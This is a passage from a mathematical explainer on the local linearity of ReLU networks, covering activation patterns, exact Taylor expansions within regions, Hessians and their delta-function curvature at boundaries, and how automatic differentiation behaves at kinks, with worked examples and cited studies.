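At (2, 1) the pattern is 1110, so $D_1$ is the identity matrix and $D_2$ keeps $a_3$ but removes $a_4$. The product is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

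The first-layer biases contribute −6 to the offset, the second-layer biases another −6, and the output bias 1, for a total of −11. The local function is $9x_1 + 3x_2 - 11$, which agrees with the table of regions and gives 18 + 3 − 11 = 10 at (2, 1).

Each entry of $J$ is also a sum over paths through neurons that are on, where each path contributes the product of its weights. For the input $x_1$, the path through $a_1$ and $a_3$ contributes 3, and the path through $a_2$ and $a_3$ contributes 6. The paths through $a_4$ contribute nothing because $a_4$ is off.

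### Backpropagation computes the same product

By the chain rule, the derivative of a composed function is the product of the derivatives of its steps. In layer $k$, the weighted sums have derivative $W_k$ and the ReLUs, whose slopes are 1 or 0, have derivative $D_k$. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) defines the activation pattern as the list of these ReLU derivatives.

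Backpropagation multiplies the factors starting from the output. At (2, 1), it begins with the last layer's weights, (3, −1). The second entry becomes 0 because $a_4$ is off. Multiplying (3, 0) by $W_2$ gives (3, 6), the derivatives of $f$ with respect to $a_1$ and $a_2$. Both neurons are on, so the next step leaves both entries unchanged, and multiplying by $W_1$ gives (9, 3).

Computing the gradient from the output backward saves a lot of work. If the network has one output, backpropagation only multiplies row vectors by matrices. With 1,000 neurons in each layer, multiplying a row vector by a weight matrix takes a million multiplications, while multiplying two weight matrices takes a billion.

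The offset is $c = f(x) - Jx$, which at (2, 1) is 10 − 21 = −11. One forward pass and one backward pass at a single input therefore give us the function the network computes on the whole region, although they don't show where the region ends.

### Why there is no remainder

Suppose that $x$ and $x + d$ lie in the same region. They have the same activation pattern, and so the same $J$ and $c$. Then

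$$f(x + d) = J(x + d) + c = (Jx + c) + Jd = f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot d.$$

We haven't dropped any terms, so the remainder is zero for a step of any length inside the region. If the network has several outputs, the same equation holds for each. It also holds if $x + d$ lies on the edge of the region, because the network is continuous.

The table compares the expansion at (2, 1) with the example network's output at five other inputs. The first three are in the same region as (2, 1).

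| Input | Step from (2, 1) | Pattern | Expansion | $f$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 1110 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| (100, 50) | (98, 49) | 1110 | 1039 | 1039 | 0 |
| (2, 0.1) | (0, −0.9) | 1110 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| (2, −0.1) | (0, −1.1) | 1111 | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | 1100 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The derivation requires only that the two ends of the step share an activation pattern, not that the region is convex. Because the region is convex, every point between them shares the pattern too, so the expansion is exact all along the step. In an affine piece that isn't convex, such as the one where $f = 1$, the expansion can be exact at both ends of a step and wrong in between.

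Convexity is essential if we instead start from the second derivatives, as calculus textbooks usually do. For a twice-differentiable function, the remainder is an integral along the step:

$$R(d) = \int_0^1 (1 - t)\, d^\top H(x + td)\, d \; dt.$$

The Hessian $H$ is zero inside the region, so the remainder is zero if the whole step stays inside. Because the region is convex, the whole step stays inside if both endpoints do.

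### Matching gradients between networks

*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) was an early paper to state explicitly that, within some distance of an input to a piecewise-linear network, all Taylor terms beyond first order are exactly zero. Srinivas and Fleuret used this result to study distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of an already trained "teacher" network. In Jacobian matching, the student also learns to imitate the teacher's input gradients.

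To see why this should help, let $e(x)$ be the difference between the teacher's output and the student's. If we add a small amount of noise $\xi$ to the input without leaving either network's region, then $e(x + \xi) = e(x) + \nabla e(x) \cdot \xi$. Suppose the noise has mean zero and is independent across inputs, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each. Squaring and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(x + \xi)^2\big] = e(x)^2 + \sigma^2 \|\nabla e(x)\|^2.$$

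The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero, so matching the outputs on many noisy copies of an input is the same as matching the output and the gradient at that input. Srinivas and Fleuret slightly overstate the result when they describe the error in this equation as exactly zero for piecewise-linear networks. They assume Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size and so will sometimes push an input into another region.

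They tested the method on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher had nine layers and was trained on all the data, while the student had four layers and often saw only a small part of it. The table shows the student's test accuracy in percent. In both rows, the student also learned from the correct labels.

| Training images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
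|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Matching outputs and gradients | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |

The gradient term helped most when data were scarce and hurt when the student had the full dataset, possibly because many examples already constrain the slopes between them. The gradient term would then add little and compete with the other training objectives.

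The same calculation applies without a teacher. If the target is a fixed label, its gradient is zero, and training on noisy inputs amounts to penalising the network's own large gradients. In a test with strong noise, the network with the largest penalty classified 45.0% of images correctly, compared with 17.7% for a network with no penalty. On clean images, the penalised network was less accurate, at 61.4% compared with 64.8%.

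### The Hessian is zero, but the network is not affine

Since $J$ and $c$ are constant inside a region, differentiating $Jx + c$ twice gives zero, so the input Hessian of every logit is zero inside every region. To show that it is zero almost everywhere, we also need to check that the region boundaries have zero volume.

For each possible pattern of the earlier layers, a neuron's pre-activation has one affine formula. Unless the formula is constant, the inputs where it equals zero form a hyperplane. There are finitely many neurons and patterns, so all these inputs lie in finitely many hyperplanes, each with zero volume. In the example, the whole boundary lies in seven lines: $x_1 = x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, $x_1 - x_2 = 2$, $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$ and $x_2 = 0$. In unusual networks, a pre-activation can be zero on a whole area, but the ReLU outputs a constant 0 there,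 so the network is still affine on that area.

As with a single ReLU, the network can have a zero Hessian almost everywhere without being affine, because its gradient changes only at the excluded inputs. In the example, the gradient is (9, 3) at (2, 1) and (0, 0) at (1, 0.5), yet the Hessian is zero at every point but one on the straight path between them. Integrating the Hessian along this path would therefore give no change in the gradient. The gradient changes in a single jump six sevenths of the way along, where the path crosses the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$.

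Adding up the gradient along the same path gives the correct output. Over the first six sevenths of the path, $f$ falls at a rate of 10.5 per full path length, then stays constant, so it drops by 9 in total, from 10 to 1. This works because the network's output is continuous even where its gradient jumps.

### Losses and probabilities curve inside a region

For the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives two terms:

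$$H_{\text{loss}} = J^\top M J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k} H_k, \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $H_k$ is the Hessian of the $k$-th logit, and $M$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. Inside a region every $H_k$ is zero, so the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input is $J^\top M J$, the formula that Singla and colleagues derived.

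This expression has a simple interpretation. When the input moves in a direction $d$, the logits change at the rates $v = Jd$, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is

$$d^\top H_{\text{loss}}\, d = \sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the variance of the rates, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never curves downwards inside a region. The curvature is large when the network gives substantial probability to classes whose logits change at very different rates, and it doesn't depend on which class is correct.

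We can see this in the example by turning $f$ into a classifier with a second logit that always equals 0. The loss Hessian is then $p(1-p)\,g g^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class and $g = (9, 3)$. At (2, 1), $f = 10$ and $p$ is almost 1, so the second derivative of the loss along $x_1$ is only 0.004. The input (1.2, 0.5) is in the same region, so $f$ has the same gradient there, but $f = 1.3$ and $p$ is about 0.79, which makes the second derivative 13.6.

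The probability can curve upward or downward, since its Hessian in this example is $p(1-p)(1-2p)\,g g^\top$, which changes sign at $p = 0.5$. A first-order expansion of a probability therefore has a remainder even for a tiny step inside a region, so it is better to expand the logits and then apply the softmax.

The loss Hessian also has low rank, which means the loss curves in only a few independent directions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so with $c$ classes there are at most $c - 1$ such directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and ten possible classes, so its loss Hessian has 3,072 rows but a rank of at most nine.

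Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, but a low-rank Hessian has no inverse. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* compared ways of changing CIFAR-10 images slightly to make a network misclassify them. A single gradient-based step cut accuracy from 79.5% to 15.3%, while a Newton-type step of the same size cut it only to 29.6%. The paper offers the Hessian's low rank, and the numerical problems that come with it, as one explanation.

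When a classifier is confident, the Hessian may add little information beyond the gradient. Suppose the predicted class is correct and the other $c - 1$ classes each have a small probability $\varepsilon$. Then $M$, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, has one eigenvalue close to $c\varepsilon$, while the others are $\varepsilon$ or zero. With 1,000 classes, the largest eigenvalue is roughly 1,000 times the next largest, and its eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits.

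Singla and colleagues proved a corresponding result for the input Hessian as the number of classes grows and the confidence approaches 1. They checked it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by comparing explanations that used only the gradient with ones that also used the Hessian. The two were similar for confident predictions but could differ considerably for uncertain ones.

### The Hessian in the weights is not zero

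The argument for a zero Hessian also fails for the weights, since the one-neuron network $f = w_2 w_1 x$ has a mixed second derivative of $x$ with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$. If $x$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are all 1 and we raise both weights by 0.1, the output becomes 1.21, but the first-order expansion predicts 1.2. The missing 0.01 comes from the mixed derivative, even though no ReLU has switched. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) works out all the entries of the Hessian for a network with one hidden layer. For each neuron that is on, it finds a mixed derivative of $x$ for the input and output weights, and of 1 for the bias and output weight.

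Some papers confuse a network's Hessian in its inputs with its Hessian in its weights. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) and *Model Merging* (2026) both argue that a ReLU network is piecewise linear and therefore has a zero Hessian in its weights almost everywhere. They conclude that the weight Hessian of the loss is $J_\theta^\top M J_\theta$, where $J_\theta$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. This formula omits the second term of the chain rule, which is not zero here. That term can be small when the predicted probabilities are close to the correct answers, so the formula may still be a useful approximation.

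Measurements also contradict the shorter formula. A matrix of the form $J_\theta^\top M J_\theta$ can't have negative curvature, for the same reason that a variance can't be negative. But *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* computed the weight Hessian of a trained classifier's loss on a single random image and found both positive and negative curvature.

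### What automatic second derivatives miss

Software such as PyTorch computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program. For a ReLU, it multiplies by 1 or 0 depending on the sign of the pre-activation. For a second derivative, it treats this 1 or 0 as a constant, whose derivative is 0, so it returns a zero input Hessian for any logit. This is correct at almost every input, but it doesn't show how the gradient changes across a boundary.

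Inside a region, a ReLU network's Hessian is zero, which is a problem for methods that use the Hessian to find interactions between inputs. The entry for two different inputs measures whether the effect of one depends on the value of the other. This entry is zero even if the network computes exclusive or, in which the effect of each input depends entirely on the other.

A common solution is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function before differentiating. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. *H-Sets* (2026) still takes this approach, but with a different smooth function that gave less noisy explanations. The second derivative then depends on how much smoothing we choose. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives $\beta/4$ as the maximum for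 SoftPlus, which occurs at $z = 0$. At $z = 1$, the second derivative is about 0.2 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.0005 for $\beta = 10$.

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ReLUs unchanged and smooths the network's output by averaging it over Gaussian noise added to the input. The averaging has to come before the differentiation, because the Hessian at each noisy input is zero, and so is the average of those Hessians. The Hessian of the averaged output is generally nonzero. For a single ReLU with noise of standard deviation 1, the slope of the averaged function at $x$ is the fraction of noisy inputs that are positive. This fraction rises steadily as $x$ increases, and its rate of increase at $x = 0$, which is the second derivative there, is about 0.4.

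Their method needs only ordinary gradients. It draws random noise vectors $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and averages $\delta\,\nabla f(x + \delta)^\top / \sigma^2$, which measures how the gradient varies with the direction of the noise. They tested it on a network that had memorised a function with interaction strengths of 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. Except at the smallest noise levels, the estimate at the origin stayed close to their average, 2.5. The SoftPlus version gave 2.5 only within a limited range of $\beta$.

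Second derivatives also matter when a network is trained to solve a differential equation. A physics-informed neural network takes a position or time as its input, and its training loss measures how badly its output violates the equation. Suppose the equation is $u'' + b(x) = 0$ and $u$ is a ReLU network. The software always returns $u'' = 0$, so the loss depends only on $b$ and training can't reduce it. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) therefore rules out ReLU for second-order equations and uses a smooth activation function.

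One might expect ReLU to work if the loss contains only first derivatives, but training must then differentiate $u'$ with respect to the weights. Some of this derivative survives: the slope of $w_2 w_1 x$ is $w_2 w_1$, whose derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2$. This is why Jacobian matching can train a ReLU network at all. What the software misses is the effect of moving a boundary. Take $u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and suppose we want to reduce

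$$\int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\,u'(x)^2 \, dx = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t).$$

Increasing $t$ shortens the interval on which the slope is 1, so the derivative with respect to $t$ is −½. But at each $x$ the slope is 0 or 1, and the software treats it as constant, so the software returns a derivative of 0 and $t$ never changes.

*On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (Rowan, 2025) demonstrates this error in practice. Rowan trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to solve $u'' + 100\sin(3\pi x) = 0$ by minimising an energy that contains $u'$ but not $u''$. The ReLU version produced a jagged, inaccurate solution, while the same network with a smooth activation function succeeded. The ReLU network had enough capacity, since it could fit the correct solution when trained on it directly. But when Rowan restarted the energy training from this fit, the network drifted back to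 the inaccurate solution.

Two changes each removed the problem, which supports his diagnosis. One was squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous. The other was keeping the ordinary ReLU but estimating each derivative by moving a weight up and down by 0.001 and recomputing the energy, though this requires two evaluations for every weight. A step of finite size can move a boundary past one of the points where he evaluated the energy, and the estimate then includes a change that the derivative at a single setting of the weights misses.

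## What happens to the gradient at the boundary between two regions?

When an input crosses a boundary, a neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps from one constant vector to another. Suppose that only neuron $j$ switches. As we saw when comparing regions with affine pieces, the functions on the two sides then differ by $c_j z_j$. We call $c_j$, the rate at which $f$ changes with the neuron's output, its downstream slope. Taking gradients gives the jump:

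$$\nabla f_{\text{on}} - \nabla f_{\text{off}} = c_j \nabla z_j.$$

Since $z_j$ is zero all along the boundary, its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the jump in the gradient of $f$. The slope of $f$ along the boundary is therefore the same on both sides, as continuity requires. If the slopes differed, the two affine functions would agree at one point of the boundary but disagree further along it.

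In the example network, (2, 1) has the pattern 1110 and the gradient (9, 3), while (1, 2) has the pattern 0110 and the gradient (6, 6). The patterns differ only in $a_1$. This unit reaches the output through $a_3$, with weights 1 and 3, so $c_1 = 3$, and the gradient of $z_1$ is (1, −1). Switching $a_1$ off therefore subtracts (3, −3) from (9, 3), which leaves (6, 6). The boundary is the line $x_1 = x_2$. $f$ rises at a rate of 12 on both sides in the direction (1, 1), which is parallel to the line. Its rate in the direction (1, −1), which crosses the line, is 6 where $a_1$ is on and 0 where it is off.

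In a network with several outputs, each output has its own downstream slope, but they all share the same $\nabla z_j$. When one neuron of the digit network switches, the gradients of all ten logits therefore change by multiples of the same 784-dimensional vector.

The jump is zero if $c_j = 0$, as happens between the four regions where $f = 1$ in the example. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines the boundary as the set of inputs where the gradient is discontinuous, which excludes crossings where the jump is zero.

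### The exact error of a linear prediction

Suppose that we use the gradient at $x$ to predict the output at $x + d$, and that the straight path $x + td$ crosses boundaries at $t_1, \dots, t_m$ between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in the slope along $d$ at the $k$-th crossing. The slope at any point of the path is the starting slope plus all the changes so far. Adding up the slope over the whole path gives

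$$f(x + d) = f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot d + \sum_{k=1}^{m} (1 - t_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

The last term is the prediction's error. Each change in slope affects only the part of the path after it.

The step from (2, 1) to (1, 2) is (−1, 1), and the prediction is 10 − 9 + 3 = 4, but the true output is 7. The path crosses one boundary, at its midpoint (1.5, 1.5). The slope along the step is −6 before the crossing and 0 after it, so the error is 6 × ½ = 3.

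The sign of each term depends only on the downstream slope. If a neuron turns on, the slope along the path changes by $c_j \nabla z_j \cdot d$, and $\nabla z_j \cdot d$ is positive because $z_j$ is rising. If it turns off, both signs flip. Either way,

$$\Delta = c_j\,|\nabla z_j \cdot d|.$$

A crease with positive $c_j$ bends the function upwards whichever way we cross it. In a network with one hidden layer and only positive output weights, a linear prediction can therefore be too low but never too high. Most networks have mixed signs, so errors from different boundaries can partly cancel.

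For example, on the straight path from (2, 1) to (2, −3), the predicted output at the end is 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, but the true output is 6. The table lists slopes per unit of distance travelled.

| Crossing | Neuron | Slope before | Slope after | Change | Distance left | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | $a_4$ turns on | −3 | −5 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, −1) | $a_2$ turns off | −5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 14 |

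The contributions add up to 8, the full error. If we stop at (2, −1.4) instead, the contributions are −2.8 and 2.8. They cancel, so the prediction is correct there, even though it is wrong everywhere between (2, 0) and that point. A correct prediction at a distant input is therefore poor evidence that the network is affine in between.

The formula is exact, but we can't evaluate it from the gradient at $x$ alone, because it requires the position and size of every crossing. We have to measure how large the error is in trained networks.

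### The curvature is on the boundaries

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and its curvature is concentrated at the boundaries between regions. The smooth approximation SoftPlus illustrates this. Its second derivative is a bump centred on zero with height $\beta/4$. The area under the bump is always 1 because the slope rises from 0 to 1. As $\beta$ grows, SoftPlus approaches ReLU and the bump gets taller and narrower.

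The limit is the Dirac delta, $\delta(z)$, which is zero except at $z = 0$ but has an integral of 1. No ordinary function has both properties, so the delta is defined by its effect inside an integral, where it picks out the value of a function $\varphi$ at zero: $\int \varphi(z)\,\delta(z)\,dz = \varphi(0)$. In this extended sense, the second derivative of ReLU is $\delta(z)$.

Near the boundary of neuron $j$, away from other boundaries, the Hessian of the network is likewise

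$$H = c_j\,\delta(z_j)\,\nabla z_j \nabla z_j^\top.$$

With this Hessian, the textbook remainder integral from the previous section gives the correct error even when the step leaves the region. The integral equals $(1 - t_j)\,c_j\,|\nabla z_j \cdot d|$, which matches the error found earlier.

The deltas also contain the interactions between inputs that an ordinary Hessian misses. For the exclusive-or network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the mixed second derivative is $\delta(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\delta(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ touches the unit square only at a corner, so the first term contributes nothing to the integral over the square. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ crosses the square from corner to corner, and the second term contributes −2. The integral therefore equals the interaction $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$.

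Averaging over noise, as Torop and colleagues do, spreads each delta out into ordinary curvature with the shape of the noise's density.

We can also add up a function's curvature over an area. The Hessian at a boundary has rank one (*Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, 2021), so it has a single nonzero singular value. We can therefore find the total curvature by multiplying the length of the gradient jump between each pair of neighbouring regions by the area of the face they share, then summing over all pairs. In the example, the jump across $x_1 = x_2$ has length $3\sqrt{2}$. The segment of this boundary from (1, 1) to (2, 2) has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it contributes 6. Unlike a count of regions, this total gives little weight to boundaries where the gradient barely changes and none to those where it doesn't change.

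The usual definition of this total integrates the size of the Hessian, which doesn't work for deltas. *Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization* (2022) extends the definition by duality, measuring the Hessian through its integrals against other functions. For networks with one hidden layer, *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the Laplacian, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The Laplacian of such a network is a sum of deltas on the neurons' hyperplanes, each weighted by the size of the kink. Hyperplanes extend to infinity, so the total is finite only within a bounded set of inputs.

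### Inputs exactly on a boundary

At an input on a visible crease, the gradient does not exist, but $f$ still has a one-sided derivative in every direction $d$, which is the rate at which $f$ starts to change as we leave the input along $d$. For ReLU at 0, this derivative is 1 to the right and 0 to the left. At (1.5, 1.5) in the example, it is 6 in the direction (1, −1) and 0 in the opposite direction. If $f$ had a gradient there, the two rates would be negatives of each other.

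At a point on the boundary, the first-order expansion is still exact for small steps if we let the gradient depend on the direction of the step. *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) uses an expansion of this kind for the training loss as a function of the weights. If $M$ pre-activations are zero at the point, the regions around it can have up to $2^M$ different gradients.

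$M$ can be nonzero in practice, even though the boundary has zero volume. Yun and his co-authors trained small networks with one hidden layer on random data and counted how often a data point put a neuron's pre-activation within 0.00001 of zero. With 1,000 inputs, 10 neurons and 10,000 data points, the average was 1,058 out of 100,000 pairs of neuron and data point. A standard normal distribution of pre-activations would give about one. A data point that gives a neuron a pre-activation of zero lies on a boundary in the input space, so training had moved boundaries onto the data. They trained for 200,000 steps with a shrinking step size to settle deep in a valley of the loss, so shorter training may have a weaker effect.

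The Clarke subdifferential replaces the missing gradient with a set. To find it, we take the gradients at nearby inputs where they exist, let those inputs approach the point, and collect all the limits. We then include every weighted average of these limits. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval [0, 1]. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) describes this interval geometrically as the slopes of all the lines through the origin that never rise above ReLU.

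For the example at (1.5, 1.5), the Clarke subdifferential is the segment between (9, 3) and (6, 6). Each element of the set is called a Clarke subderivative. At the corner (1, 1), where four regions meet, the gradient approaches (9, 3) from one region, (6, 6) from another and (0, 0) from the other two, so the subdifferential is the triangle with those three vertices. Inside a region, the subdifferential contains only the ordinary gradient.

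### How automatic differentiation can be wrong

Software has to return some number for the slope of ReLU at 0. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all return 0 (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*). This is valid for a single ReLU, because any slope in [0, 1] is valid at that point, but it can give a wrong derivative when the chain rule combines several ReLUs.

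The standard counterexample is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x.$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At $x = 0$, however, automatic differentiation returns 0 because it assigns slope 0 to both ReLUs. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose slope does change at 0. The slope is ½ on the left and 1 on the right, so the Clarke subdifferential at 0 is [½, 1]. Automatic differentiation again returns 0, which is outside this interval.

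Activation patterns explain both failures. Software that uses a slope of 0 at a kink treats the neuron as off, so it computes the gradient for the pattern in which every neuron with a zero pre-activation is off. In the counterexample, no input near 0 has both ReLUs off, so the software returns the gradient of a region that doesn't exist.

The answer also depends on how we write the function. Bertoin and his co-authors use the expression

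$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + s\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x\big),$$

which equals ReLU($x$) for any number $s$, because the bracket is always zero. At $x = 0$ the software assigns slope 1 to the bracket and returns $s$. We can make it return 1,000.

For input gradients, such failures occur only in unusual networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) considers networks in general position, where no more than $d$ neurons' boundaries meet at any point of a $d$-dimensional input space. For these networks, if each ReLU can take any slope in [0, 1] at its kink, the chain rule produces exactly the Clarke subdifferential at every input. Networks that are not in general position form a set of zero volume in parameter space. The counterexample is one of these networks because it has only one input but two boundaries at the same point.

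The example network meets the condition. At (1.5, 1.5), the software treats $a_1$ as off and returns (6, 6), one end of the correct segment. At (1, 1), it treats $a_1$ and $a_3$ as off and returns (0, 0), a corner of the correct triangle. Both are valid subderivatives, but neither describes how the output changes in every direction, so an explanation based on one of them reflects only one side of the crease.

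Design choices can put an input exactly on a boundary. In a network without biases, every pre-activation is zero at the input 0, so the software returns a zero gradient there whatever the weights are. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) describes the set of all gradients that the chain rule can give at this input when each ReLU may have any slope in [0, 1]. It distinguishes this set, a "conservative gradient", from the Clarke subdifferential. Similarly, in a convolutional network whose first layer has no biases or normalisation, every neuron in that layer that covers only black pixels has a pre-activation of exactly zero. Such a neuron contributes nothing to the gradient the software computes, even if brightening those pixels would turn it on.

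### When the answer is a Clarke subderivative

Most research on this problem concerns the training gradient, which is taken with respect to the weights and biases. Lee, Park and Aiken proved that, if every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation computes this gradient correctly wherever it exists. If a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, changing its bias moves it through the kink, so the output can be differentiable only if the neuron has no downstream effect. Automatic differentiation then multiplies the slope it assigns to the neuron by zero, so the choice of slope doesn't affect the result. They also proved that, where the gradient doesn't exist, automatic differentiation still returns a Clarke subderivative, as long as it uses either the left-hand or the right-hand slope at each kink. Both results are for a single data point.

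Park, Chun and Lee (2024), in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?*, asked whether the software is still guaranteed to return a Clarke subderivative when neurons share biases or have none, when the network uses max pooling, when the loss covers a minibatch of several data points, or when the software uses other slopes at kinks. The table summarises their theorems and counterexamples.

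| Network and training setup | Always a Clarke subderivative? |
|---|---|
| Own bias for each neuron, one data point | Yes |
| No such biases | No |
| Own bias for each neuron, minibatch, arbitrary slopes at kinks | No |
| Own or shared biases, minibatch, consistent slopes at kinks, no max pooling | Yes |
| The same, with max pooling | No |

Slopes are consistent if, within a layer, the software uses the same mixture of the left-hand and right-hand slopes at every kink. ReLU has only one kink, so any fixed value in [0, 1] qualifies. Consistency helps when several data points put the same neuron at its kink. If the software uses the left-hand slope for all of them, the gradient it computes is the limit of true gradients at nearby parameter values, because lowering the bias slightly moves all the points to the left of the kink. If it used the left-hand slope for one data point and the right-hand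 slope for another, no change in the bias could produce both slopes.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, also has kinks wherever two numbers tie for the maximum. For networks with max pooling or inconsistent slopes, Park and his co-authors derived conditions that guarantee a correct answer at a particular training step, and checked these conditions during training.

Their first test used three networks on MNIST, one each with the activation functions ReLU6, HardTanh and HardSigmoid. Each function has two kinks, and PyTorch uses slope 0 at both, which is the left-hand slope at one and the right-hand slope at the other. Over 9,380 training steps, the networks landed exactly on a kink an average of 0, 9.8 and 13.8 times, respectively. The condition for a correct answer held at every step in all five runs of each network.

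The second test used three convolutional networks with max pooling on CIFAR-10. Between 3% and 4% of the maxima in the first pooling layer were ties. Many were harmless because they came from identical patches of the image, but that layer also had other ties in 1,436 to 3,905 of the 7,820 steps, depending on the network. The condition again held throughout. The counterexamples therefore seem to be rare in ordinary training, at least for these small image datasets.

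These results don't guarantee a correct input gradient, because their proofs rely on changing the biases, which the input gradient holds fixed. If we give each of the two ReLUs in the counterexample its own bias and set both biases to zero, the software returns a valid subderivative with respect to the weights and biases but still returns the wrong slope with respect to $x$.

### How often computers hit a kink exactly

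A set of zero volume has zero probability if inputs and weights are arbitrary real numbers. But computers use a finite set of numbers, which itself has zero volume, so a guarantee that holds "almost everywhere" need not hold at any of them. Lee, Park and Aiken construct a program that places a pair of opposing ReLUs at every number the computer can represent. The program computes $x$ plus a constant, yet differentiation software can return the wrong slope at every one of those numbers.

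They also proved a bound for realistic networks. If each neuron has its own bias, the fraction of representable weight settings at which a ReLU network has no derivative is at most the number of neurons divided by the number of representable values. With a million neurons and 32-bit numbers, this is about 0.02%. With 16-bit numbers there are only 65,536 values, so the bound for a network of that size exceeds 100% and is useless.

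The bound assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding turns out to matter more. Bertoin et al. trained two copies of a network on MNIST in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same starting weights and data but with the slope at 0 set to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The copies stayed identical until step 65, when a pre-activation in the first layer came out as exactly zero, and then they drifted apart. The smallest pre-activations in each minibatch were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$, close to the precision of 32-bit numbers. The copies didn't separate in 64-bit arithmetic.

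To measure the frequency, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and ran each on all of MNIST.

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight draws with at least one affected minibatch | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Affected minibatches | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Median change in an affected gradient, relative to its length | 117 | 25 | 0 |

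Their abstract states that the choice of slope changes the result "around half of the time" in 32-bit arithmetic. That figure refers to the first row, which records whether anything changes in a pass through the whole dataset. For a single minibatch, the figure is two in a million. When the choice does matter, the two gradients differ by many times the length of the original.

These frequencies are for random weights. They could be higher after training if training moves boundaries onto the data, as it did for Yun and his co-authors. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy when the slope assigned to ReLU at 0 was more than about 0.1 from zero, and the default of 0 worked best. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the pre-activations during training, removed the difference.

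You can easily check whether the convention matters for a single input gradient by running the network and looking for pre-activations that are exactly zero. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic will usually remove zeros caused by rounding, but not those caused by black pixels and missing biases.

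## Does the input gradient alone determine the output?

In general, the input gradient alone does not determine the output. Within a region the network computes $f(x) = \nabla f \cdot x + c$, so the gradient determines how the output changes between any two points of the region, but not the output's level, which also depends on the offset $c$. With $D$ inputs, this affine function has $D + 1$ parameters, and the gradient gives all of them except $c$. For each logit of the digit network, that is 784 of 785 parameters.

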